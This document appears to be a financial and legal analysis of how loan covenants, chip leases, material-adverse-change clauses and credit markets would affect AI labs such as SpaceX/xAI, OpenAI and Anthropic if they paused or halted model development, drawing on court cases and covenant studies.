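Financial tests can miss a disaster that happens between two quarter-ends or hasn't yet reached the accounts, so lenders add a clause on material adverse change. Usually the clause only requires the borrower to state, at signing or with each draw, that no such change has occurred. Less often, the change is itself an event of default, which lets lenders demand repayment of money they have already lent. Strong borrowers rarely accept that version.

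Neither of SpaceX's bank contracts lists a material adverse change as an event of default. On the day of signing, the bridge agreement's definition of the term covered harm to SpaceX's business, operations or financial condition. Afterward it covered only harm to the ability of SpaceX and its guarantors to meet their obligations, to the validity of the contract, or to the lenders' rights. SpaceX's second draw, for repaying xAI's notes, didn't require a new statement that no such change had occurred. If the revolver uses the same definition, SpaceX could withdraw Grok and lose all the revenue from it without causing a material adverse change, as long as it could still pay its debts.

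OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts may define the term more broadly, to include harm to the business itself. Their banks would then have to persuade a court that a halt was serious enough, and courts have set a high standard. Many of the leading decisions concern buyers who tried to get out of mergers. In *In re IBP* (2001), a Delaware judge applying New York law ordered Tyson Foods to buy the meatpacker IBP, even though IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen by 64% from a year earlier. One bad quarter wasn't enough, because the harm had to threaten the company's earning power for a long time. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), another Delaware judge expected the harm to last for years rather than months.

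In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court for the first time let a buyer abandon an acquisition because of a material adverse change. Akorn, a generic drug maker, had lost a quarter of its revenue in a year, and its operating profit had turned into a loss. The court saw no sign that the decline would soon end.

An English judge applied similar reasoning to a loan in *Grupo Hotelero Urvasco v Carey Value Added* (2013), a dispute over financing for a hotel development. The judge held that a change in the borrower's financial condition is material only if it significantly affects the borrower's ability to repay and isn't temporary. The lender has to prove the change, and it can't rely on circumstances it already knew about when it signed.

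Pan Am collapsed much faster. Delta Air Lines had agreed to finance Pan Am's reorganization but withdrew in December 1991, after bookings dropped sharply within weeks. In *Pan Am v. Delta* (1994), a federal judge in New York found a material adverse change and held that Delta had been entitled to withdraw.

A training pause looks more like IBP's bad quarter, because the lab keeps its revenue at first, while a full halt looks more like Pan Am, because revenue disappears at once and the lab may be unable to say when it will return. A bad year also matters less to a company's buyer, who may hold it for decades, than to a bank with a short loan. If a credit line ends in October 2027, as OpenAI's probably does, a year without revenue could decide whether the banks are repaid.

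#### When the borrower chose the harm

The usual wording gives a lab little support for arguing that its own decision to halt is not the kind of "change" lenders had in mind. SpaceX's definition covers any material adverse effect or development, whatever its cause. The judge in *Akorn* said that merger contracts generally leave the risks of a company's own business with that company and pass only general market risks to the buyer. A management decision to stop selling is clearly a risk of the company's own business. Loan contracts also tend to have fewer exceptions for market or legal changes than merger contracts do, so banks could often rely on harm from those changes too.

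The lab's better argument is that it chose to halt and can reverse the harm. Unlike a factory that has burned down, a lab that has kept its models and staff can resume sales quickly. If it has set a restart date, the banks will struggle to prove lasting harm. The argument weakens if the lab has said it will resume only once researchers solve some safety problem, because nobody knows when that will be.

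Anthropic could also argue that its banks knew it might halt development. Its prospectus warns that models could develop faster than its safeguards, and the *Grupo Hotelero* decision stops lenders from relying on circumstances they already knew about. But a possible halt differs from one already under way, and the English rule would help Anthropic more if it had told the banks before signing that it planned to stop sales on a certain date. English decisions also don't bind courts applying New York law, which governs SpaceX's revolver and most large US bank loans.

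### The auditor's doubts and the lab's own words

The bridge agreement required SpaceX to deliver annual accounts within 120 days of the year's end, with an auditor's report free of any "going concern" qualification, a statement of serious doubt that the company can keep operating. Under US accounting rules, that assessment covers the year after the accounts are issued. SpaceX had fifteen business days to correct a failure to meet this requirement. A borrower with the same terms and a calendar financial year would have to deliver its 2026 accounts by April 30, 2027, and an uncorrected failure would become a default around May 21.

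A training pause would rarely cause such doubts, since it usually lowers spending. A full halt could cause them at a lab with no other business, even if it held enough cash for several months. OpenAI's quarterly loss already exceeds its revenue, so its auditor would closely examine a plan to give up that revenue. The lab could address the doubts with firm promises of new money from shareholders or a detailed plan to cut costs.

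SpaceX's bank contracts also make it a default for the borrower, a guarantor or an important subsidiary to admit in writing that it can't pay its debts as they fall due. There is no grace period. A lab announcing a halt could trigger a clause like this weeks before it missed a payment, by carelessly writing to suppliers that it couldn't pay them.

### How missed rent could reach SpaceX's other debts

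SpaceX's bank agreements have a cross-default clause, which can apply before other lenders demand early repayment. A cross-acceleration clause would apply only after they had done so. In the bridge agreement, the cross-default clause covered debts and guarantees of more than $500 million. The revolver has the same clause, probably with the same threshold.

The threshold applies to the whole debt, not the missed payment. If CTC, the xAI subsidiary that rents chips from Valor's vehicle, missed one installment on a lease with $4 billion outstanding, the default would count once any grace period had run out, however small the installment.

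The clause covers the lease only if the lease counts as debt. The bridge agreement counts several kinds of obligation as debt if they appear as liabilities on the balance sheet. Pau and Weinberg reported in The Information that SpaceX recorded the Valor lease as $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025, so it very probably qualifies. A guarantee also counts as debt, even when the obligation it covers isn't a loan, so SpaceX's guarantee of the January lease could trigger the clause even if the lease did not.

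In March 2026 the banks added an exception for some chip and data-center financings. A default on one of these doesn't count as a cross-default if the debt is non-recourse and the default doesn't threaten SpaceX's ability to pay the banks. Non-recourse lenders can claim the chips but can't pursue SpaceX or the companies that guarantee its bank debt.

The Valor leases almost certainly fall outside this exception. Apollo says SpaceX guarantees the January lease, which gives the lessor a claim on SpaceX itself. The 2025 lease may have only X.AI Corp.'s guarantee, but CTC owes the rent, and the bridge agreement names CTC Property as a guarantor of the bank debt. If SpaceX left Valor to pursue the subsidiary for missed rent, the missed rent would be an event of default on SpaceX's own revolver. If CTC filed for bankruptcy while it was still a guarantor, the revolver's lending commitments would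 end automatically.

The larger chip lease of December 2026 creates a more direct path to default, because SpaceX itself owes the rent. secwatch.observer describes the rent in the October version as payable quarterly in advance. If the signed lease kept that term, SpaceX could miss a payment at the start of a quarter in which it had planned to stop using the chips.

Because Valor's vehicle isn't a subsidiary of SpaceX, its failure to repay Apollo's funds would not trigger the clause or put SpaceX in default, provided that CTC had paid its rent.

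#### From the revolver to the notes

The chain may end here, because the banks have no loan to call in on an undrawn revolver. Investment-grade notes usually have either a cross-acceleration clause, which is triggered when another lender demands early repayment, or no such clause. Canceling an undrawn line is not a demand for early repayment, so if SpaceX's $25 billion of notes follow that pattern, the cancellation would not entitle the holders to call in their notes.

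The noteholders might be able to act if a lessor demanded all the remaining rent at once. That demand could be an acceleration if the notes' terms count leases as debt. The trustee or holders of a quarter of the notes would then typically have to give notice, and SpaceX would have a short time to pay the lessor. The notes' definition of debt is not public, so this is an inference from common practice.

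If noteholders and lessors did act together, the notes and the balance of a fully used December lease would come to $68.6 billion. That figure excludes the Valor leases and does not subtract what the chips would sell for. SpaceX had $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September. Because the notes rank equally with SpaceX's other ordinary debts, noteholders would have to share that cash with any lessor claiming a shortfall.

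Conversely, if SpaceX breached the revolver by permanently closing its AI business, a lessor with a cross-default clause might gain rights even if SpaceX had paid all its rent. The leases' terms are not public. SpaceX could avoid this risk by canceling the revolver before closing the business.

The March 2026 refinancing showed how closely such contracts depend on one another. SpaceX could not close the bridge loan while it was in default on its revolver, and the banks' waiver of that default could not take effect without the bridge loan, so SpaceX had to complete both at almost the same time.

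### When a government orders the halt

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress in early December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous AI models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the proposals was law at the time, but any of them could let the government order a lab to do what it might otherwise choose to do.

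SpaceX promised in the bridge agreement to comply with applicable law. The agreement defines "Laws" to include government orders, requests and agreements, whether or not they have legal force. If a lab with the same terms halted development at a regulator's informal request, it could say it was keeping its promise to lenders. Defying a binding order could break the promise if the consequences threatened the lab's ability to pay, and an unpaid court judgment of more than $500 million would be a separate event of default after sixty days.

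A lab that obeyed an order might still break its other promises. The promise not to permanently close a substantial portion of the business has no exception for closures required by law. If Congress permanently banned SpaceX's AI business, SpaceX would have to close it, and its banks could call that a breach. An order that expired after a year, or that ended once a model passed a safety evaluation, would not make the closure permanent.

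New York courts rarely excuse a borrower because circumstances have changed. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance that its lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator because the parties could have foreseen the problem and dealt with it in the lease. A lab that borrows while Congress is debating bills like these could hardly claim that an order to stop was unforeseeable, so it would still owe interest, just as it would still owe chip rent.

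A lab that halts development voluntarily, even for good reasons, may breach a promise to run its business as it has in the past. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), the seller of a group of luxury hotels had closed two of them and cut back the others early in the pandemic. A Delaware judge held that the seller had broken such a promise, even if its response was reasonable, and the state's supreme court agreed. The seller should have asked the buyer for consent. SpaceX's bank contracts don't contain that promise, but a lender that wanted to prevent a safety halt could ask for it.

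SpaceX promised to preserve the licenses and permits material to its business, unless its board decides that one is no longer desirable and losing it does no material harm to the company or its lenders. A board that chose to halt development could use this exception to let a permit lapse, if that did the lenders no material harm. The exception would be harder to use if a regulator revoked a permit the board still wanted, though SpaceX would have thirty days after written notice to recover it. The lawsuit over the gas turbines at Colossus 2 could raise this issue even without a new AI law, if a court found that SpaceX needed permits it did not have.

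### Which clauses a halt would breach

The table covers SpaceX's revolver unless it names another borrower. In the full-halt scenario, xAI stops training and withdraws Grok, while SpaceX keeps renting out chips. Every payment is on time except in the row on missed rent.

| Clause | Training pause | Full halt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the nature of the business | No breach | No breach | Contract wording; SpaceX had no AI lab when it signed |
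| Permanent closure of a substantial portion | No breach | No breach; possible breach if chip rental also ends for good | Contract wording and revenue shares |
| The same clause at a lab that sells only AI | No breach | Possible breach if the halt is permanent | Inference from SpaceX's contracts |
| European ban on suspending the business, at a lab that sells only AI | No breach | Breach | Standard European form; not known to be in any lab's contract |
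| Sale or licensing of a material business | Possible breach if SpaceX sells chips or licenses models | Possible breach if SpaceX sells chips or licenses models | Contract wording; exemptions inferred |
| Upkeep of properties | No breach if SpaceX maintains idle sites | No breach if SpaceX maintains idle sites | Bridge agreement; revolver probably similar |
| Material adverse change as an event of default | No breach | No breach | No such event in the contract |
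| Statement of no material adverse change, at OpenAI or Anthropic | No breach | Possible breach | Court decisions; contract terms uncertain |
| Accounts without a going-concern qualification, at a lab that sells only AI | No breach | Possible breach | Inference from the bridge agreement |
| Cross-default after missed chip rent | Breach | Breach | Contract wording; $500 million threshold inferred from the bridge agreement |
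| Compliance with an order to halt | No breach | No breach | Bridge agreement; revolver probably similar |
| Preservation of licenses, if a regulator revokes one | Possible breach | Possible breach | Bridge agreement; revolver probably similar |

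## Waivers, higher prices and the need to borrow again

Studies of ordinary US companies suggest that lenders who gain the right to call in a loan usually renegotiate it instead, as SpaceX's banks did in March 2026. Lenders can also put pressure on a lab that has kept to its loan terms, by charging more for its next loan or refusing to make one. In November 2026 investors charged about 2.3 percentage points more to finance SpaceX's chips than they had charged SpaceX in June for debt due in the same year, though SpaceX had broken no known covenant in between.

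### What SpaceX's banks changed in March 2026

The *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* identifies three defaults on the revolver. SpaceX had allowed prohibited liens, taken on prohibited debt, and failed to add certain subsidiaries as guarantors. The debts that came with xAI and X probably explain all three.

The waiver seems to have cost SpaceX little. The agreement includes no waiver fee, although a separate letter could contain one. SpaceX paid the agent's legal costs and gave up any claims it had against the banks over the contract. Five lending entities signed, including Bank of America and Citibank. The contract required consent only from the Required Lenders, so one reluctant bank could not have blocked the waiver.

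The banks also made the leverage test easier to pass. SpaceX had been able to subtract only 50% of its unrestricted cash from its debt, and the amendment raised this to 85%. Until its stock market listing, SpaceX could also leave out up to $19.5 billion of lease debt. On the March 31 figures, the old formula gives a ratio of about 3.5, close to the limit of 3.75. Subtracting 85% of the cash lowers it to 2.6, and leaving out the $9.0 billion owed on the Valor leases, if they qualified, lowers it to about 1.1. Under the old formula, another $1.2 billion of net debt would have put SpaceX in breach. (The contract defines EBITDA more generously than SpaceX's published figure does, so the true ratios were probably lower.)

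The exclusion for leases ended with the June listing, so finance leases now count as debt in the test. These very probably include the chip lease that SpaceX committed to in October and signed on December 1.

The contract's definition of EBITDA also lets SpaceX add back losses from "abandoned, closed or discontinued operations". If SpaceX closed xAI permanently, it could probably leave xAI's losses out of the test, although the closure might break a different promise. If it only paused xAI, it would have to keep counting those losses, because the business would not be closed.

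SpaceX's banks had good reasons to agree, because SpaceX was about to repay most of the debt that had caused the problem and several of the banks were about to earn fees on its IPO. A lab that asked for a waiver during a full halt could offer neither. If it had drawn on its credit line, it might also have to pay more interest while the default lasted. SpaceX's credit line adds two percentage points during a default, or $100 million a year if the full $5 billion is borrowed.

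### What usually follows a breach

More than a quarter of listed US companies broke a financial covenant over roughly a decade ending in the mid-2000s, and lenders rarely responded by demanding early repayment. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examines the filings of all US nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008 and finds that 10% to 20% of them reported a breach in any one year.

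After a breach, these companies cut capital spending, made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt and paid less to shareholders. Their chief executives also became more likely to leave. Many of these changes coincided with loan amendments that tightened restrictions on the company. Operating results and share prices then improved, and the three economists conclude that creditors made the average company more valuable. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in spending, because companies often recover after a bad year anyway.

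A company in breach might also cut its spending because business is bad, not because its lenders pressed it to. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, separated the two causes by comparing companies just on either side of a covenant limit, a method called a regression discontinuity design. For example, a contract might require short-term assets to at least equal short-term liabilities. A company with a ratio of 1.01 is in nearly the same condition as one with 0.99, but only the second has given its lenders the right to call in the loan. If the second company then invests less, its lenders are the likely cause.

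Chava and Roberts applied this method to covenants on that ratio and on net worth. They found that after a breach, quarterly capital spending fell by about 1% of a company's capital, to about 13% below its previous level. The fall was concentrated in companies whose lenders had more reason to distrust the managers or knew less about the business.

A 13% cut is far from a halt. It would have reduced SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 from $18.3 billion, according to the broker XTB, to just under $16 billion.

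Renegotiation is also common when nothing has gone wrong. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, followed 1,000 bank loan contracts of listed US companies. Borrowers and lenders renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term contracts before they fell due, often making large changes to the amount, length or interest rate. They often did so because they had learned something new about the company's prospects, or because credit had become cheaper or scarcer, and rarely because of default or financial distress. A lab that planned to pause could therefore ask for looser terms before it broke any, and its banks would find the request fairly ordinary.

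### How far the studies apply to a lab

The studies are a reasonable guide to a training pause that leads to a narrow breach. After a narrow breach, lenders mostly want the borrower to spend less, and a paused lab has already cut its spending. The studies are a poor guide to a full halt, because Chava and Roberts studied companies that barely missed a limit, and nearly all of those companies still had products to sell. A lab with no revenue could miss a revenue or leverage test by a wide margin, and its lenders would have to consider whether it could ever repay them.

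Labs are also unusually hard for lenders to judge, because they keep their research secret and its value depends on models that don't exist yet. Spending fell most among borrowers of this kind in Chava and Roberts' sample. But creditors would have little chance of removing some labs' leaders. Elon Musk, for example, expected to hold about 82% of the votes at SpaceX after its listing.

The type of debt matters more than either of these differences. The studies cover bank loans, but much of what labs owe is rent on chips or notes held by many investors. In a typical bank contract, lenders with more than half the debt can waive a broken financial test, but postponing or reducing a payment requires the consent of each lender affected. The lessor of SpaceX's new chips has to repay about $44 billion of its own debt from the rent, so it would probably need its investors' consent to accept a lower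 rent. A lab could thus get a waiver for a broken financial test fairly easily, but would find it much harder to get relief from the rent, and the rent is likely to be the bigger problem.

A waiver could also make it harder to end a pause if lenders required a cap on capital spending in return. In earlier work, Nini, Smith and Sufi found that 32% of the bank loan contracts they examined had such a cap, and that lenders were more likely to impose one as the borrower's credit worsened. A paused lab could easily accept a cap, since it isn't buying many chips. But if the cap were $10 billion a year, for example, the lab would need its banks' consent to resume building at anything like SpaceX's present pace.

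### Whether lenders would want a pause

A lender receives only its interest and principal, even if the borrower invents something worth trillions, but it can lose most of its money if the borrower fails. Lenders therefore tend to prefer safer plans than shareholders do. Jensen and Meckling described this conflict in a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm.

A hypothetical lab owes $20 billion. If it keeps training, it has an even chance of being worth $200 billion or $10 billion. If it pauses and its customers stay, it will be worth $60 billion. If it pauses and its customers and investors leave, its chips and old models will be worth only $8 billion. The table gives the average result for each side, ignoring interest.

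| Decision | Lenders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | $15 billion | $90 billion |
| Pause, customers stay | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Pause, customers and investors leave | $8 billion | Nothing |

In the second row, the pause leaves the lenders better off than continued training would, and the shareholders worse off. In the third row, it leaves both worse off, so the lenders would join the shareholders in opposing it. The lenders' view of a pause depends on whether the lab could repay them from what it already has.

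SpaceX's noteholders are probably closer to the second row, because Starlink can pay their interest without any new AI model. Investors in the chip financing also seem to have wanted safety above all. In EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026), Apollo describes the deal as designed to protect against downside risk. A pause would worry these investors if it lowered the resale value of chips, but not if Grok fell behind its rivals while SpaceX kept paying rent.

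xAI's lenders in 2025 were closer to the third row. xAI earned less than the interest it owed, so they relied on new investors who were paying for future models. Banks can also lend in expectation of a share sale, as SpaceX's did with the bridge loan. A pause announced in May might have lowered the share price and worried those banks. They had a wide margin, though, because SpaceX could have raised three-quarters less than it did and still repaid them in full.

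Some creditors also profit when the labs expand. Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes in place of rent and also designs chips that Anthropic will need if it keeps expanding. Nvidia invested in the Valor fund that buys Nvidia's chips. These two companies might oppose a pause even if it made the labs more likely to pay their existing debts, because they would lose future sales.

A lab can't assume that its creditors will agree with one another. A bank with a small share of an undrawn line may welcome lower spending, while a chip supplier that has lent to the same lab wants it to order more. Banks also don't always want a borrower to invest less after a breach, because they may do better by supporting its growth if it has good prospects.

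### What the October deal shows

SpaceX's bank contracts limit how much a loss of confidence can raise its borrowing costs. If its credit ratings fell to the lowest level in the revolver's price list, its margin over SOFR would rise from 1 percentage point to 1.25. With the full $5 billion drawn, the increase would add $12.5 million a year in interest. The price of a new loan has no such limit, as SpaceX found when it arranged the chip financing in October.

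Investors had doubts about SpaceX's debt even at the first sale in June. The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) described a borrower that was burning cash and relying on future growth, unlike a typical investment-grade company. The price of the new notes then fell sharply. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights told reporters that the losses had made some clients wary of the chip deal, according to Cailian Press' (财联社) *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026).

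The table shows the price from June, when SpaceX (2026) announced the rates on its own notes. DiMauro and Hoffman, and then Hoffman (2026) in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, reported the October figures while the deal was being arranged.

| Date in 2026 | Debt | Interest rate or yield |
|---|---|---|
| June 23 | SpaceX notes due 2031 | 5.35% |
| June 23 | SpaceX notes due 2056, its most expensive | 6.65% |
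| October 22 | Chip financing, part backed by chips | About 7.75%, expected |
| October 22 | Chip financing, lowest-rated part | About 8.3%, expected |
| October 26 | Chip financing, most expensive part | Up to 8.75%, expected |
| November 19 | Chip financing, $4.37 billion due 2031 | 7.666% |
| November 19 | Chip financing, $25.2 billion, the largest part | 8.259% |

Comparing the debts due in 2031 is fairer than comparing the most expensive parts, since investors usually want more interest on a thirty-year note. The gap between the 2031 debts is 2.3 percentage points. A general rise in interest rates could explain part of it, but the average investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95% on the day the chip notes were priced, and the largest part of those notes cost 2.31 points more. The premium reflects more than fear of AI companies, because investors also disliked the complicated structure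 and were unsure how long the chips would keep their value. It can't be read as a forecast that SpaceX will default.

SpaceX could afford the extra interest. Paying about 8.28% instead of 5.95% adds about $2.5 billion over a fully used lease, and SpaceX's third-quarter revenue alone was nearly six times that.

Investors also ordered more of the debt at that price than was on offer, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs enlarged the sale to about $44 billion, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). BlackRock and other large investors had committed in advance.

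Other borrowers may not have had that choice. Musk wrote in a post quoted by Stanciuc that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue independent of AI data centers. He said SpaceX could still borrow because of its credit rating and its income from Starlink and rocket launches. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, placed SpaceX between mature technology companies such as Google and Meta and younger ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

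Musk's claim is too strong if it covers the leading labs. The day after his post, three banks and Blackstone announced their $63 billion financing for Anthropic, which earns nearly all its money from AI. His warning was mainly about smaller companies that rent out chips, and it probably describes them better. Still, access to credit can change within weeks, and labs that rely on it have no contract guaranteeing the next loan.

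High borrowing costs discourage a lab from expanding, so by themselves they tend to slow development. For a lab that has halted development, they become a problem only if it still needs to borrow.

### Late maturities and early spending

None of the three companies is known to have a large bond or bank loan due within a year, but they will need money much sooner to fund their planned spending.

| Company | Repayment of debt | Spending | Money available |
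|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | First notes due in 2031; chip leases repaid quarterly | $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 | $51.3 billion of cash on September 30 |
| OpenAI | Credit line undrawn at last report and probably open until October 2027 | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in the third quarter | $11 billion raised in November; total cash not disclosed |
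| Anthropic | $6.2 billion of debt, on various terms | $70 billion of computing bills due within twelve months | About $222 billion before recent spending |

SpaceX's dependence on outside money comes mostly from AI. In 2025 its operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash and it invested $19.6 billion. Lenders and shareholders covered the $12.8 billion gap. The AI segment's capital spending that year was $12.7 billion, so without it SpaceX could have paid for nearly all its other investment itself. The gap widened in the first quarter of 2026, when operations brought in $1.0 billion and capital spending was $10.1 billion.

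A training pause that also stopped chip purchases would therefore remove most of SpaceX's reason to borrow. The company could then wait for better prices, as long as its existing rent and interest payments didn't use up its cash first.

OpenAI has no rocket or satellite business to fall back on. Its investors could add $9 billion to the $11 billion they provided in November, according to Deutscher. The full $20 billion would cover about five and a half months of losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, so it is unlikely to run out of money soon, but it has not published how much of the March money remains.

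OpenAI's larger expenses are still to come. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. The payment schedule isn't public, but if OpenAI spread that sum evenly over ten years, it would pay $66.5 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. If it paused training before its planned listing in 2027, investors might offer less money or none, because many of them are paying for models it hasn't built. Even if OpenAI met all the terms of its bank loans, it could still have to resume training to attract new money, or ask its suppliers for easier terms.

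### Which costs a pause would stop

A lab that pauses can stop ordering chips at once, let short-term rentals expire, and cut research staff after paying severance. But it must keep paying interest on its debt and rent under long contracts. According to Cailian Press, KBRA says SpaceX's new chip lease has a hell-or-high-water clause, which makes the rent unconditional, and that the quarterly rent is meant to repay the lessor's debt in full.

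Whether a pause reduces a lab's need for money depends largely on the share of its spending that is already committed. Suppose a lab has OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and loss of $10.9 billion, and spends $8 billion a quarter on training, a figure invented for illustration. After the pause begins, its revenue falls by 5% a month. The table shows how much the lab saves and when its lost revenue exceeds that saving. It excludes what the lab would save by no longer serving customers who leave.

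| Training costs already committed | Saved each quarter | Loss before revenue falls | Lost revenue exceeds saving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6 billion | $4.9 billion | Seventh quarter |
| 50% | $4 billion | $6.9 billion | Fourth quarter |
| 75% | $2 billion | $8.9 billion | Second quarter |

If 25% of its costs are committed, the lab needs less outside money for a year and a half after pausing, which is long enough to renegotiate contracts or wait out a bad credit market. If 75% are committed, the pause reduces that need for only about three months. After that, the lab loses more each quarter than it did before, and it has to raise money while its product is aging. If every lab paused, the savings would last longer, but the committed costs wouldn't fall.

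Even generous lenders could give a lab only limited help with its computing bills. Anthropic's computing costs for the next twelve months are about eleven times its reported debt. Postponing one month of those payments would therefore help it almost as much as if its lenders forgave all its debt.
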